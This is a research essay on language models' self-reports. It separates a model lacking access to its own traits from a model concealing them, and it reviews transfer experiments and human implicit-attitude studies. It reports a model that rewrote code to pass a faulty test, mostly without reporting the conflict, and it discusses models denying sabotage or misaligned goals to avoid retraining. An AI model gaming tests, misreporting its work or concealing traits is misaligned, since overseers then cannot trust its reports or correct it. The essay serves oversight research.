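# Missing self-knowledge or concealment: how confusing the two biases studies of language models' self-reports

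## Self-reports, transfer tests and the two ways a report can fail

A self-report is a language model's answer to a question about itself, such as what it can do, what it prefers or how it would act in a given situation. Researchers have had some success in training models to report harmless traits accurately. Accurate reports of traits that reflect badly on a model are harder to get, and people who work on AI safety want those most. When a model describes its harmless traits correctly and its bad ones falsely, it may lack information about the bad ones, or it may have the information while something pushes its answers away from the truth.

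Two experiments, taken together, show the problem. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of 100 characters with randomly drawn preferences, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. They then trained the model to state how much each consideration counted for some of those characters. For the characters left out of this second round of training, the correlation between the stated weights and the weights behind the model's actual choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

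Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, came close to asking a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whether it cheats, which nobody asked GPT-4o in that experiment. They gave it 200 short workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped so that the whole test suite appears to pass. It never chose the shortcut. They then gave it 120 runs at small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. They told it to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted once every test passed, which no honest solution could achieve. In 103 of the 120 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its program to satisfy the faulty test, and it clearly explained the conflict in its closing report in only 19 of those 103.

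We need to explain how one model could be accurate about its preferences in condos but wrong about its honesty. This example is hypothetical and combines two results. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol no training in self-report, and turning down a shortcut in a written dilemma is not quite the same as denying a habit.

### From training to test

A *disposition*, or trait, is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. An *innocuous trait*, such as a preference for large flats, is neutral to admit. A *sensitive trait*, such as a tendency to sabotage work, reflects badly on the model or invites correction.

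Traits are hard to specify because the situations are part of the definition. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the agents that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, the agents didn't cheat in any of the 280 runs, across seven models. So GPT-5.6 Sol's trait is probably something like "makes the tests pass when the instructions leave the priority open", and a model with that trait could deny, with some justification, that it cheats. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which compares models' agreement with statements about themselves to their conduct in scenarios, contains a similar caution. A model that says it generally puts the other person's perspective first, and then advises against doing so where that person's opinion is harmful, has not necessarily described itself wrongly.

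Researchers use *fine-tuning* to change a model's traits or its reports. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its initial training sets them by having the model predict text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, adjusting the parameters so that the model is more likely to produce it.

A *self-report transfer study* trains or validates a model's reports about some of its traits and tests its reports about others. It needs a known truth to start from. Researchers can measure a trait that the model already has, or they can implant one, which gives an *implanted-trait model* (the literature often calls it a model organism). Plunkett and colleagues implanted theirs. For each character they drew five numbers between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the goods on offer, such as ceiling height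 or square footage. If ω₁ to ω₅ are these weights and o₁ to o₅ are an option's scores on the five attributes, put on a common scale, the character picks whichever option has the higher total

ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅.

A character with weights of +80 on ceiling height and −30 on floor space would prefer condos with high ceilings and little floor space. The model saw 50 such choices per character, 5,000 in all, but was never shown the characters' weights.

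To check whether the model had learned the intended tastes, the researchers had it make 50 new choices for each character. They then estimated the weights it was really using with logistic regression, a statistical method that infers each factor's influence from a series of either-or choices. This step matters because a report has to match what the model does, which may differ from what the experimenters meant to teach it.

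The researchers then fine-tuned the model to report its tastes, using questions about 50 of the characters paired with the correct weights, and tested it on the other 50. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. The tastes of the untrained half are *held-out traits*, which the model has but was never shown the right answers about. The questions came in separate conversations from the choices, so the model could not infer its tastes from choices it had just made.

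Another control checks for guessing. Someone who knows nothing about a particular buyer can still guess that the buyer likes high ceilings, and be right more often than not. Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original GPT-4o, without the implanted tastes, and its answers correlated with the trained model's weights at only 0.10. Common sense was nearly useless because the tastes were random. When the questions are about a model's conduct, the model can answer from a *generic prior*, which is what it would say about AI assistants in general. Those answers can pass for self-knowledge whenever the model is typical.

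Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new characters whose tastes had not been implanted, and the reports improved there too, from 0.46 to 0.71. This transfer was still only from one kind of purchase to another, and they note that they did not test processes other than choices of this sort. A study that bears on safety has to test transfer to a less similar case, by holding out a sensitive trait from training. The *transfer gap* is how much less accurate reports are on that trait than on innocuous traits after the same training.

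### Where the idea came from, and why overseers want it

The plan goes back to Perez and Long (2023), *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, who were concerned with whether AI systems might have experiences or desires that matter for their own sake. We usually learn about such states in humans by asking, but asking a language model is nearly worthless, since a model trained on human writing will produce "I am in pain" because humans write it.

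As a remedy, Perez and Long proposed training models on many questions about themselves that have checkable answers, such as which inputs they can take, how accurately they answer questions on a given topic, and which part of a text most influenced their answer. They would keep some whole categories of question out of the training. In their example, a model learns to apply concepts such as "uncertainty" and "task performance" to itself. The researchers then check whether it can also apply "internal representation" without training on it, before asking about "desire", where nobody knows the correct answer. Success on held-out categories, especially ones very unlike the training questions, would justify some trust in the model's answer about desire. Perez and Long were not confident that this would work, and they listed reasons why it might not, two of which are discussed below.

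The same plan suits *misaligned dispositions*, tendencies to pursue ends or use means that a model's developers did not intend. Plunkett and colleagues name power-seeking motives as something that training in self-report might help to bring out. Self-report is attractive mostly because the alternatives have gaps, whereas the model itself is present for everything it does. Behavioural tests remain the standard tool, but Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that they cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks with tools and several parties are especially resource-intensive to stage. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes that a second model reading transcripts has only the visible output to go on, and that tools that translate a network's internal activity into words recover only what they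 can decode and sometimes make things up.

Self-reports that bear on moral status, such as reports of feelings, can err in either direction. A companion chatbot may learn to claim feelings because users like it, while another company trains its model to disclaim them. With misalignment such as sabotage, nearly all the pressure is towards denial. But sabotage can in principle show up in behaviour, whereas nobody knows what would establish that a model is in pain. Researchers can therefore build experiments in which they know whether a model has a bad trait.

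In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) use the term "interrogation" for questioning a model about its objectives and conduct, and say the main weakness of this method is that models can lie. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds the other weakness, that an honest model can still be wrong because its reports are only as accurate as its self-knowledge.

### Access and willingness

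Those two weaknesses correspond to two quantities. *Access* means the model has information about its own trait in a form it can use in its answers. *Willingness* is the chance that a model with access reports the trait truthfully.

A network can contain everything it needs to produce a behaviour and still be unable to use that information to report the behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests that faithful reports depend on the model representing its preference where the parts of the network that produce the answer can use it. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why dispositions might be especially hard to access. A model computes how it will answer a particular prompt while processing that prompt, so a report might draw on that computation. But no single pass through the network computes how often the model would cheat across a thousand different tasks. That tendency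 exists only as the policy that the parameters implement. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a model could be good at predicting its next answer and very bad at describing its character.

The programming runs show how easy it is to conclude too soon that a model has access to information about its own tendencies. In 91 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 103 cheating runs, two judge models agreed that its reasoning had recognised the contradiction between the test and the specification. But recognising a contradiction in the current task is different from having information about how it tends to resolve such contradictions. The dilemmas were also presented in fresh conversations that included none of that reasoning.

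An accurate answer also doesn't prove that the model has special access to its own states. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. Song and colleagues argue that introspection requires *privileged* access, meaning a process more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. Plain access is a weaker condition, and it is enough for an overseer who wants to learn of a tendency to sabotage, since a true report is useful wherever the model got it. An answer based only on a generic prior is not useful, because it would be the same whether or not this particular model had the trait.

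*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise separates willingness from ability. It defines ability as being able to operate a tool for reporting one's own misbehaviour, and treats willingness to use the tool as a disposition in its own right. It then infers that models that are skilled with tools but seldom report themselves must be unwilling. That inference is fair when a model has just carried out an act and the record is still in its context. It is much weaker when the model would have to report a disposition, because a model can be skilled with the reporting tool and still lack access to the disposition. A model can be willing or unwilling to report only what it has access to, and a simple formal model of reports makes this dependence exact.

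### Concealment, suppression and ignorance

A false report despite access, caused by pressure on the answer, is *motivated misreporting*. The pressure can come from two places.

In *strategic concealment*, a model gives a false answer because it serves one of the model's goals. Perez and Long raised this possibility for systems that pursue an objective by any means that works. Such a system might claim that it will feel sad unless the user helps, because the claim gets it help. A model with a misaligned goal has a plainer reason to deny it, since its developers will probably train the goal away if the model admits to having it.

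*Trained suppression* does not require the model to have a goal. After the initial training on text, developers usually fine-tune a model on human judgements of its answers, and raters may reward some kinds of self-description and mark down others. Perez and Long note that developers can do this on purpose or as a side effect. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of training has left models more averse to calling themselves "harmful" or "unsafe" than "non-compliant". In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) base their theory partly on the finding that later training suppresses a model's first-person claims to certain experiences, while the model still readily makes the same claims about others. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) deals with models that claim to have no preferences while their output implies that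 they do. Even if a preference is harmless, such as one for large flats, asking whether the model has preferences at all may be sensitive because it may trigger a trained denial.

Strategic concealment should weaken when the model has evidence that an admission will have no bad consequences for it, whereas trained suppression should depend on the topic and wording, whatever the stakes. The two can also coincide, because a habit trained for ordinary reasons may happen to protect one of the model's goals.

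"Motivated" need not imply conscious intent in either case. It means that the falsehood depends on the pressure, so the answer changes if the pressure is removed and the model's information stays the same. Ozer and Nti similarly use "functional self-control" to describe a pattern in behaviour, without making any claim about temptation or stress.

A model that is simply ignorant has no access to information about its own conduct, but it may not answer that it doesn't know. It can fall back on the generic prior, in which an AI assistant does not cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol might report that it would turn down 200 shortcuts because it has no record of what it does under a contradictory test, because training has taught it that assistants answer such questions this way, or because an honest answer would lead to retraining. The output is the same in all three cases. Suppression is also hard to distinguish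 from ignorance if no rewording, change of incentives or further training ever brings the information into an answer, because it is then unclear what the model still has access to.

Anyone who finds that a model's reports are accurate about flats but false about cheating can therefore misread the result in two ways. They may mistake concealment for a limit of introspection, and prescribe more training in self-knowledge for a model that already has the knowledge. Or they may mistake a limit of introspection for concealment, and conclude that a model is lying when it doesn't have the knowledge to report. The two errors distort trust in self-reports in quite different ways.

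## Why the same test scores fit several explanations

Suppose researchers train models to describe themselves, then ask 100 models with a harmless trait whether they have it, and 82 say yes. The researchers ask the same kind of question of 100 models with a bad trait, such as a tendency to sabotage work, and only 26 say yes. At least three explanations would fit these invented numbers.

A model that has a trait can arrive at "yes" by two routes. It may have access to the fact and report it, or it may have no access and guess, going by the generic prior. Let a be the probability that a model has access to the trait, w its willingness, and g the rate at which models without access say yes. The *admission rate*, which is how often models that have the trait say that they have it, is then

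a·w + (1 − a)·g.

The formula treats access as all or nothing, though a model might have only a vague idea of its own conduct. It also assumes that a model answers no when it has access but doesn't tell the truth. A more realistic formula would have more unknowns, so even more combinations of values would fit the same score.

The models have no reason to hide the harmless trait, so w = 1. If g = 0.1, a score of 82% requires a = 0.8. Eighty of the hundred models know about the trait and say so, and two of the other twenty guess yes.

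For the bad trait, we can't assume that w = 1. Access may still be 0.8 while willingness has fallen to 0.3. Then 24 of the 80 models that know about the trait admit it and two of the other 20 guess yes, for a total of 26. This is motivated misreporting, because 56 models give a false answer about something they know. Alternatively, willingness may still be 1 while access has fallen to about 0.18. Then about 18 models know about the trait and report it, and about 8 of the other 82 guess yes. The total is again 26, but no model has hidden anything. Mixtures also fit, such as a = 0.4 with w = 0.5. Every pair for which a·(w − 0.1) = 0.16 gives the same score.

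The same scores are also possible if no model has access to either trait. With a = 0, the formula reduces to g, so the admission rate is the rate of guessing yes. Models would get these scores by guessing yes 82% of the time about the harmless trait and 26% of the time about the bad one. In that case, the training taught the models nothing about themselves, and the high score on the harmless trait is no more trustworthy than the low one.

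### Changing the pressure or the access

These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one of the quantities and holds the others fixed. The table shows the admission rate for the bad trait after each change. The last column shows the share of models *without* the trait that would claim to have it.

| Explanation of the 26% | a | w | g | Pressure removed (w = 1) | Access made perfect (a = 1) | Models without the trait say yes |
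|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated misreporting | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 82% | 30% | 2% |
| Missing access | 0.18 | 1 | 0.1 | 26% | 100% | 8% |
| Generic prior only | 0 | unknown | 0.26 | 26% | equal to w | 26% |

If the pressure to hide disappears, models that were misreporting admit the bad trait as often as the harmless one, while models that lacked the information answer as before. A mixture of the two causes gives a rate in between, such as 46% for a = 0.4 and w = 0.5. Perfect access barely helps if the models already had the information, but it brings full admission if lack of information was the only obstacle. Under the generic prior, nobody can predict the effect of perfect access, because models that never had the information have never had to choose whether to report it.

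Both experiments depend on the change working. Assuring a model that an admission will have no consequences may not affect trained suppression. The score would then stay at 26%, which would look like missing access.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A prompt such as "many models have bad habits they don't mention, so be frank" may simply make models guess yes more often. If a = 0 and the prompt raises g from 0.26 to 0.7, the admission rate rises to 70%. The prompt would seem to have stopped models from concealing the trait, although no model has revealed anything about itself. Researchers can detect this by giving the same prompt to models that lack the trait and checking whether they start confessing too.

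### Why the false admission rate exposes guessing

The *false admission rate* is how often models that lack a trait say that they have it. If models with access correctly say no, only those without access can say yes, and the rate is (1 − a)·g. This is also the second term of the admission rate. Subtracting one from the other leaves

admission rate − false admission rate = a·w,

provided that access and guessing are the same in both groups of models. If no model has access, the difference is zero however high or low g is. In the example, models without the harmless trait would claim it 82% of the time, exactly as often as models that have it.

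Suppose half of the models tested have each trait and half lack it. Under the generic prior, their answers about the harmless trait and the bad trait are each right 50% of the time, so there is no transfer gap in accuracy, even though admission rates differ by 56 points. A study that questions only models with the trait can't detect that accuracy is equal.

The false admission rate is much less useful for telling missing access from motivated misreporting. With g = 0.1, missing access predicts a rate of 8% and misreporting predicts 2%, so an experimenter testing 50 models without the trait would expect about four false admissions under missing access and one under misreporting. And g is rarely known. With a = 0.6, w = 0.3 and g = 0.2, widespread misreporting gives an admission rate of 26% and a false admission rate of 8%, the same as missing access gives with g = 0.1. Removing the pressure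 would still separate the two explanations, because the admission rate would be 68% under misreporting and 26% under missing access.

The models without the trait also need the same training in self-report as the others. If the training examples mostly had "yes" as the right answer, the models may have learned to say yes. Plunkett and colleagues put the questions to the original model, but that wouldn't reveal a habit learned in training. The random tastes used in their study gave some protection against this problem. For traits that come in degrees, Blandfort and Pawar score one model's self-description against another model's behaviour. They reason that a description that fits other models equally well is generic.

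### Other differences between harmless and bad traits

If the controls rule out guessing and a gap in accuracy remains, it may not be because one trait is harmless and the other is bad, which is the difference the researchers had in mind. The two traits will usually differ in other ways, and several of these could lower accuracy without any pressure to hide.

The harmless and harmful traits may differ in strength. *Tell Me Your Biases* (Gödderz, 2023), a study of people's automatic attitudes, proposes that strong reactions reach awareness more easily than weak ones, and that even a strong one may go unnoticed until the person attends to it. Something similar could be true of models. A weight of +80 on ceiling height influences nearly every choice of condo, whereas a tendency to sabotage might affect one task in fifty. A fair comparison needs a harmless trait that is as weak as the harmful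 one.

Researchers can also easily miss rare traits. If a model sabotages 2% of its tasks, there is a 36% chance that 50 test runs will contain no sabotage. The researchers would then class the model as lacking the trait and count a truthful confession as a false admission.

Wording and format strongly affect what models say about themselves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text used in initial training but common in the small set of example dialogues used afterwards. Leaving out the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, removed most of the trained self-description and had a larger effect than any rewording of the questions. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters,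 so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown. But a study that asks about flats in one format and about sabotage in another could produce a transfer gap from the format alone. Šekrst also argues that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation, which is right for any answer the model would have given whatever was happening inside it.

The question also has to concern the same thing as the behavioural test. In *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, Gawronski (2019) points out that a test of people's relative preference for one group over another agrees better with a question about that same preference than with a question about one group alone. Similarly, the question "Do you cheat?" is a poor match for a measure of whether a model rewrites its program to pass a faulty test.

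Questions about harmless traits often concern a single answer, while questions about bad traits concern a rate across many situations. That rate may be harder for the model to access because no single pass through the network computes it. The answer also depends on what rate the model counts as a yes. A model that cheats on one task in ten and answers "no" when asked whether it cheats may not know that it cheats, may be hiding it, or may take the question to mean "Do you usually cheat?"

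A researcher can reduce most of these differences, for instance by implanting a harmless quirk and a harmful one at the same rate, in the same kind of task, and asking about both in the same words. Any remaining difference in the self-reports is then more plausibly due to one quirk being harmful.

### Why accuracy cannot identify the mechanism

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous submission to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, puts part of this problem in a general form. It borrows from the theory of causal inference, which studies when observations can reveal what causes what. An experimenter who questions a model observes

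P(R | C, D, I),

the probability of each report R given the prompt C, the examples D included with it, and a named intervention I, which is a deliberate change to the network's internal activity. The paper distinguishes two kinds of mechanism that could produce the reports. In a *grounded* mechanism, the report changes when the model's hidden state H changes and the prompt stays the same. In a *prompt-bound* mechanism, the prompt, the examples and the name of the intervention determine the report, apart from random noise, and H makes no further difference.

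A copy that doesn't use H can reproduce the answers of any grounded mechanism. The copy uses a table that lists how often the original gives each answer for every combination of prompt and examples. It looks up the right row, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses its answer accordingly. If the original says yes 82% of the time, the copy says yes whenever the number is below 0.82. Because the copy gives each answer as often as the original does on every question, more questions of the same kind can't distinguish them, however accurate the answers are. Only changing H while keeping the prompt the same can distinguish them, because that changes only the original's reports.

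No real network contains a table of every possible conversation, so this argument proves less about actual models than it may seem to. It does explain why implanted traits are so useful. Implanting a trait changes the model while the question stays the same, which is roughly the intervention the argument requires. But the trait itself has to cause the change in the report. If implanting it also teaches the model new ways of talking about itself, the reports can change even when the model has no access to the trait. The same reasoning applies to willingness, which an experimenter can measure only by changing the pressure or the information.

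The paper also reports an experiment on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1). The researchers used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity, to push each model's answers towards joy, anger, fear or calm. They then asked the unsteered model how it would answer questions about its feelings if it were steered towards, for example, joy. In the main condition, they first showed it four answers it had given when steered towards a different emotion, without telling it that the emotion was different. They scored each report by how many more words it shared with the answer for the wrong emotion than with the answer for the right one.

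Without examples, the scores were slightly on the correct side, between −0.012 and −0.025. With misleading examples, they moved to the wrong side in all three models (+0.030 for Qwen, +0.044 for Gemma and +0.114 for Llama). The effect largely disappeared when the prompt included the name of the emotion the examples came from and an instruction to disregard them. When the prompt instead falsely attributed the examples to the emotion in question, Gemma's score rose to +0.094.

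This evidence is weaker than it looks because the steered state existed only in a separate run, so the model answering the question had no such state to introspect on. Answers produced under the right steering scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so the reports hardly matched them even without misleading examples. In terms of the formula, models with little or no access were guessing, and the examples in the prompt changed their guesses.

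### How psychologists read a similar gap

Psychologists faced a similar problem when studying people's attitudes to social groups. In an Implicit Association Test, or IAT, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairing is reversed. People who sort faster with the first pairing get a score indicating a preference for White people. Researchers call this preference an *implicit* attitude and contrast it with the *explicit* attitude that people state when asked.

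The two measures agree rather poorly. People may be unaware of their implicit attitudes, as many researchers concluded, but Gawronski points out that they may also know about their reactions and hold back from stating them. Several studies have found closer agreement among people with little motivation to control prejudiced reactions. In a study by Jason Nier that *Biased by our imaginings* describes, participants' stated racial attitudes were significantly related to their IAT scores when they believed that the researchers could accurately assess their true attitudes, and so had less reason to hide them.

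In 2014 Adam Hahn and three colleagues asked people directly to predict their own scores. Participants predicted five results, such as their reactions to Black compared with White people and to celebrities compared with ordinary people, and then took the tests. Gödderz reports that within each person, predictions and scores correlated at 0.54 on average, while ordinary ratings of the same groups correlated with the scores at only 0.20. So people could say much more about their reactions than they normally did. But the correlation between people was only 0.31. Participants knew which groups they reacted to more favourably, but they were much worse at judging whether their bias was strong compared with other people's, and tended to call a strong preference mild.

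Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, then compared a sensitive subject, social groups, with a harmless one, baked goods. They had 105 people at the University of Cologne predict their IAT reactions to cakes, croissants and other baked goods, each compared with plain bread. They compared the results with those of 359 people who had done the same for social groups. The reactions were equally strong on average, which removes one of the confounds described above.

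People were readier to claim preferences about baked goods than about social groups, whether or not they had them. Where the test found a preference, people correctly predicted it 67% of the time for baked goods and 56% of the time for social groups. Where the test found no preference, they still predicted one 94% of the time for baked goods and 69% of the time for social groups. Overall accuracy was 53% for baked goods and 50% for social groups, a difference small enough to be chance, so we can't conclude from the first pair of figures that people are franker or better informed about their preferences for baked goods.

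The degrees of preference people reported do suggest some reluctance. For reactions of similar strength, people used the whole scale for baked goods but rarely went beyond "slightly more positive" for social groups. The between-person correlation was 0.39 for baked goods and 0.21 for groups, while the within-person correlation was no lower for groups. Goedderz and Hahn attribute this to differences in how people use the labels rather than in their awareness. But people might avoid strong labels for groups because they find such labels uncomfortable, or because they have had less practice describing their feelings about groups than about baked goods. Gödderz separates these two causes in theory, but groups and baked goods may differ in both discomfort and practice, so comparing them doesn't show which cause is responsible.

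Flaws in the IAT itself may partly explain the low agreement. Replication Index, a blog critical of the test, argues that a surprising score may just be measurement error. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites work suggesting that race IAT scores and self-reports reflect the same underlying attitude. But measurement error can't explain all of the disagreement. In the Cologne data, the Black–White test had a reliability of 0.72, so perfect predictions could still have correlated with scores at about 0.85, but the actual correlation across people was 0.19.

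Accurate predictions might also come from general knowledge about how people react, the human equivalent of a generic prior. Goedderz and Hahn checked this by using each participant's predictions to predict the scores of another participant chosen at random. For social groups, a stranger's predictions did nearly as well as one's own, with average coefficients of 0.42 and 0.52. For baked goods, the figures were 0.20 and 0.41. When both sets of predictions were included in the same analysis, people's own were still the stronger predictor for both subjects. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) found the same advantage for gender stereotypes. The basic result has also replicated well. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications, all run or closely supervised by Hahn, and found a corrected average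 correlation of 0.56, with 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online.

Predicting your own implicit scores better than a stranger can doesn't prove introspection, because you know your own stated opinions and could infer your reactions from them. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* makes this its main objection and reports eight experiments with 6,794 participants. The researchers created new attitudes in the laboratory and pushed implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions, so that someone who relied on explicit opinions would predict the wrong result. On average, predictions matched the direction of the explicit attitudes. The coefficient relating predictions to implicit scores was 0.35 among participants whose two attitudes pointed the same way and 0.06 among those whose attitudes pointed in opposite directions.

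The objection in *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* also applies to language models. A model could pass many tests of self-report by inferring its conduct from the values it professes, and its reports would then be accurate only when it lived up to those values. This possibility remains even if attitudes created in a short experiment are too weak to notice, as the much smaller effect on implicit attitudes than on explicit ones (0.22 against 0.59) may suggest.

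## Experiments in which the model has no reason to hide the trait

A model has no reason to hide a preference for low ceilings, because no developer would retrain it for that. In an experiment on such a trait, it seems safe to set willingness at 1. Once the researchers have ruled out guessing, any inaccuracy in the reports should then be due to limited access. But these experiments can't measure how willing a model would be to admit to sabotage, because they don't test traits that are awkward to admit.

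### How much a model can say about its tastes

Plunkett and colleagues ran their experiment with randomly drawn tastes on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They told the model to decide on a character's behalf but to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They asked ten times per character, each time in a fresh conversation, and averaged the answers.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
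|---|---|---|
| Intended weights with the weights behind the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's guesses with those weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training, for held-out characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on tastes nobody implanted, before training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports on tastes nobody implanted, after training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

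The models could describe their tastes fairly well before they were trained to do so, which means that fine-tuning on choices alone had given them some access. Based on the squared correlations, GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights before self-report training and 55% after it. The true figures are probably higher, because an estimate based on 50 choices contains error. The best result for humans that Plunkett and colleagues cite is a correlation of about 0.80, or about 64% of the variation.

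The training may have given the models better access to their tastes. But fifty worked examples could also teach a model how to use the scale, for instance that negative weights are as common as positive ones. A model that already had a rough idea of its tastes would then give better numbers without learning anything more about itself.

The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence of access than the others. They concern characters such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, where GPT-4o relies on its own idea of what the character would like. The other characters' weights were drawn at random, which prevented guessing. Here the weights reflect common sense about the character, so another model with the same common sense might report them nearly as well.

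Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also teach it to say that it likes low ceilings, without any introspection. Because accuracy alone often can't show whether a model introspects, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looks for a shared process inside the network.

### Predicting one's own answers

In an earlier experiment, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about single answers instead of tastes. They told a model to suppose it had been asked to continue a phrase such as "Near the summits of Mount", and to name the second character of its continuation. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether it would produce an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000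 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it with the same kinds of question on held-out sets of prompts. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

To test whether a model knew more about itself than an outsider could learn, researchers trained it and a second model on the same records of its behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Training GPT-4o on more records of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

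Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from one of Anthropic's Claude models, with no further training in self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So its predictions changed at least partly in line with its behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to comparing two models in this way. The models may differ in which patterns they learn easily, and Llama may simply learn Llama-like patterns more easily than GPT-4o does. Running the comparison in both directions rules out one model just being better at prediction, but it doesn't rule out this difference in learning.

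Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*. While processing the question, the network computes the answer it would give and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. A network can compute "Fuji" in a single pass, but probably not a whole story.

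The training also carried over poorly to other kinds of self-knowledge. On tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the trained models improved at predicting their own output, a task that closely resembled their training, but showed no consistent improvement on the other tasks. They also did not become clearly better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

A model has nothing to gain by concealing the name of a character in a story it hasn't written. Concealment is therefore a poor explanation for these failures, even though they resemble the one that arouses suspicion when the untrained trait is sabotage. Anyone who attributes a drop in accuracy between condos and sabotage to concealment should first show that it is larger than the drop between second letters and story lengths. Blandfort and Pawar report a similar limit. The gains stayed tied to the trained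 format, and training shifted the behaviour the model was learning to predict.

Binder and colleagues tested one slightly embarrassing trait, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted whether it would be swayed with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 76.5% accuracy. Llama could therefore report the weakness, but no more accurately than another model trained on the same behaviour.

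### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also fail to report something harmless even when its network contains the information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers added a pattern to its internal activity during one of them. The model then had to identify that sentence. The researchers separately trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to do the same.

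They repeated the test at several stages in the initial training of OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published its intermediate versions. Early on, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate for guessing. By the end of the base model's training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The base model hadn't yet had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so no rater had marked down its self-descriptions. It failed early on because its answers couldn't use information that the model already contained.

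Accuracy also depended on the layer at which the researchers added the pattern. In the finished base model, it fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they did so a few layers later. A poor score in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report such things at all.

### A ban on butter that the model doesn't mention

The assumption that willingness is 1 for harmless traits is less safe than it looks. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version was trained to imitate recipes in which Agarwal had replaced these ingredients. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increased with the number of the five ingredients it left out. The training prompts never mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists free of all five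 rose from 4% to about 90% with either method.

Agarwal then asked each model to list the ingredients it would use for a dish, and then any it would avoid that a traditional chef would use. The untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five banned ingredients as ones it would avoid, compared with 0.16 for the imitation-trained model and 0.07 for the reward-trained model. Agarwal concludes that training the models to comply with the constraint weakened their ability to report it.

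But the untrained model had no ban to report, so its 0.48 out of five, or about 10%, is close to a false admission rate. The trained models' admission rates were lower, at about 3% and 1%. If models with and without a trait guess the same way, the admission rate can't be lower than the false admission rate, because the difference between them is a·w, which can't be negative. The training must therefore have changed how the models guess.

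Agarwal also asked the models what a professional chef would put in the dish. The untrained model included at least one banned ingredient 93% of the time, the imitation-trained model 36% and the reward-trained model 14%. The trained models had learned to avoid the words even when describing someone else's cooking. Agarwal then rewarded a model for leaving the ingredients out when speaking for itself and including them when describing a chef. It ended up including them almost everywhere. It complied only 3% of the time, yet it named 0.76 banned ingredients on average, more than any other version. The score seems to measure how readily a model writes "butter" at least as much as what it knows about itself.

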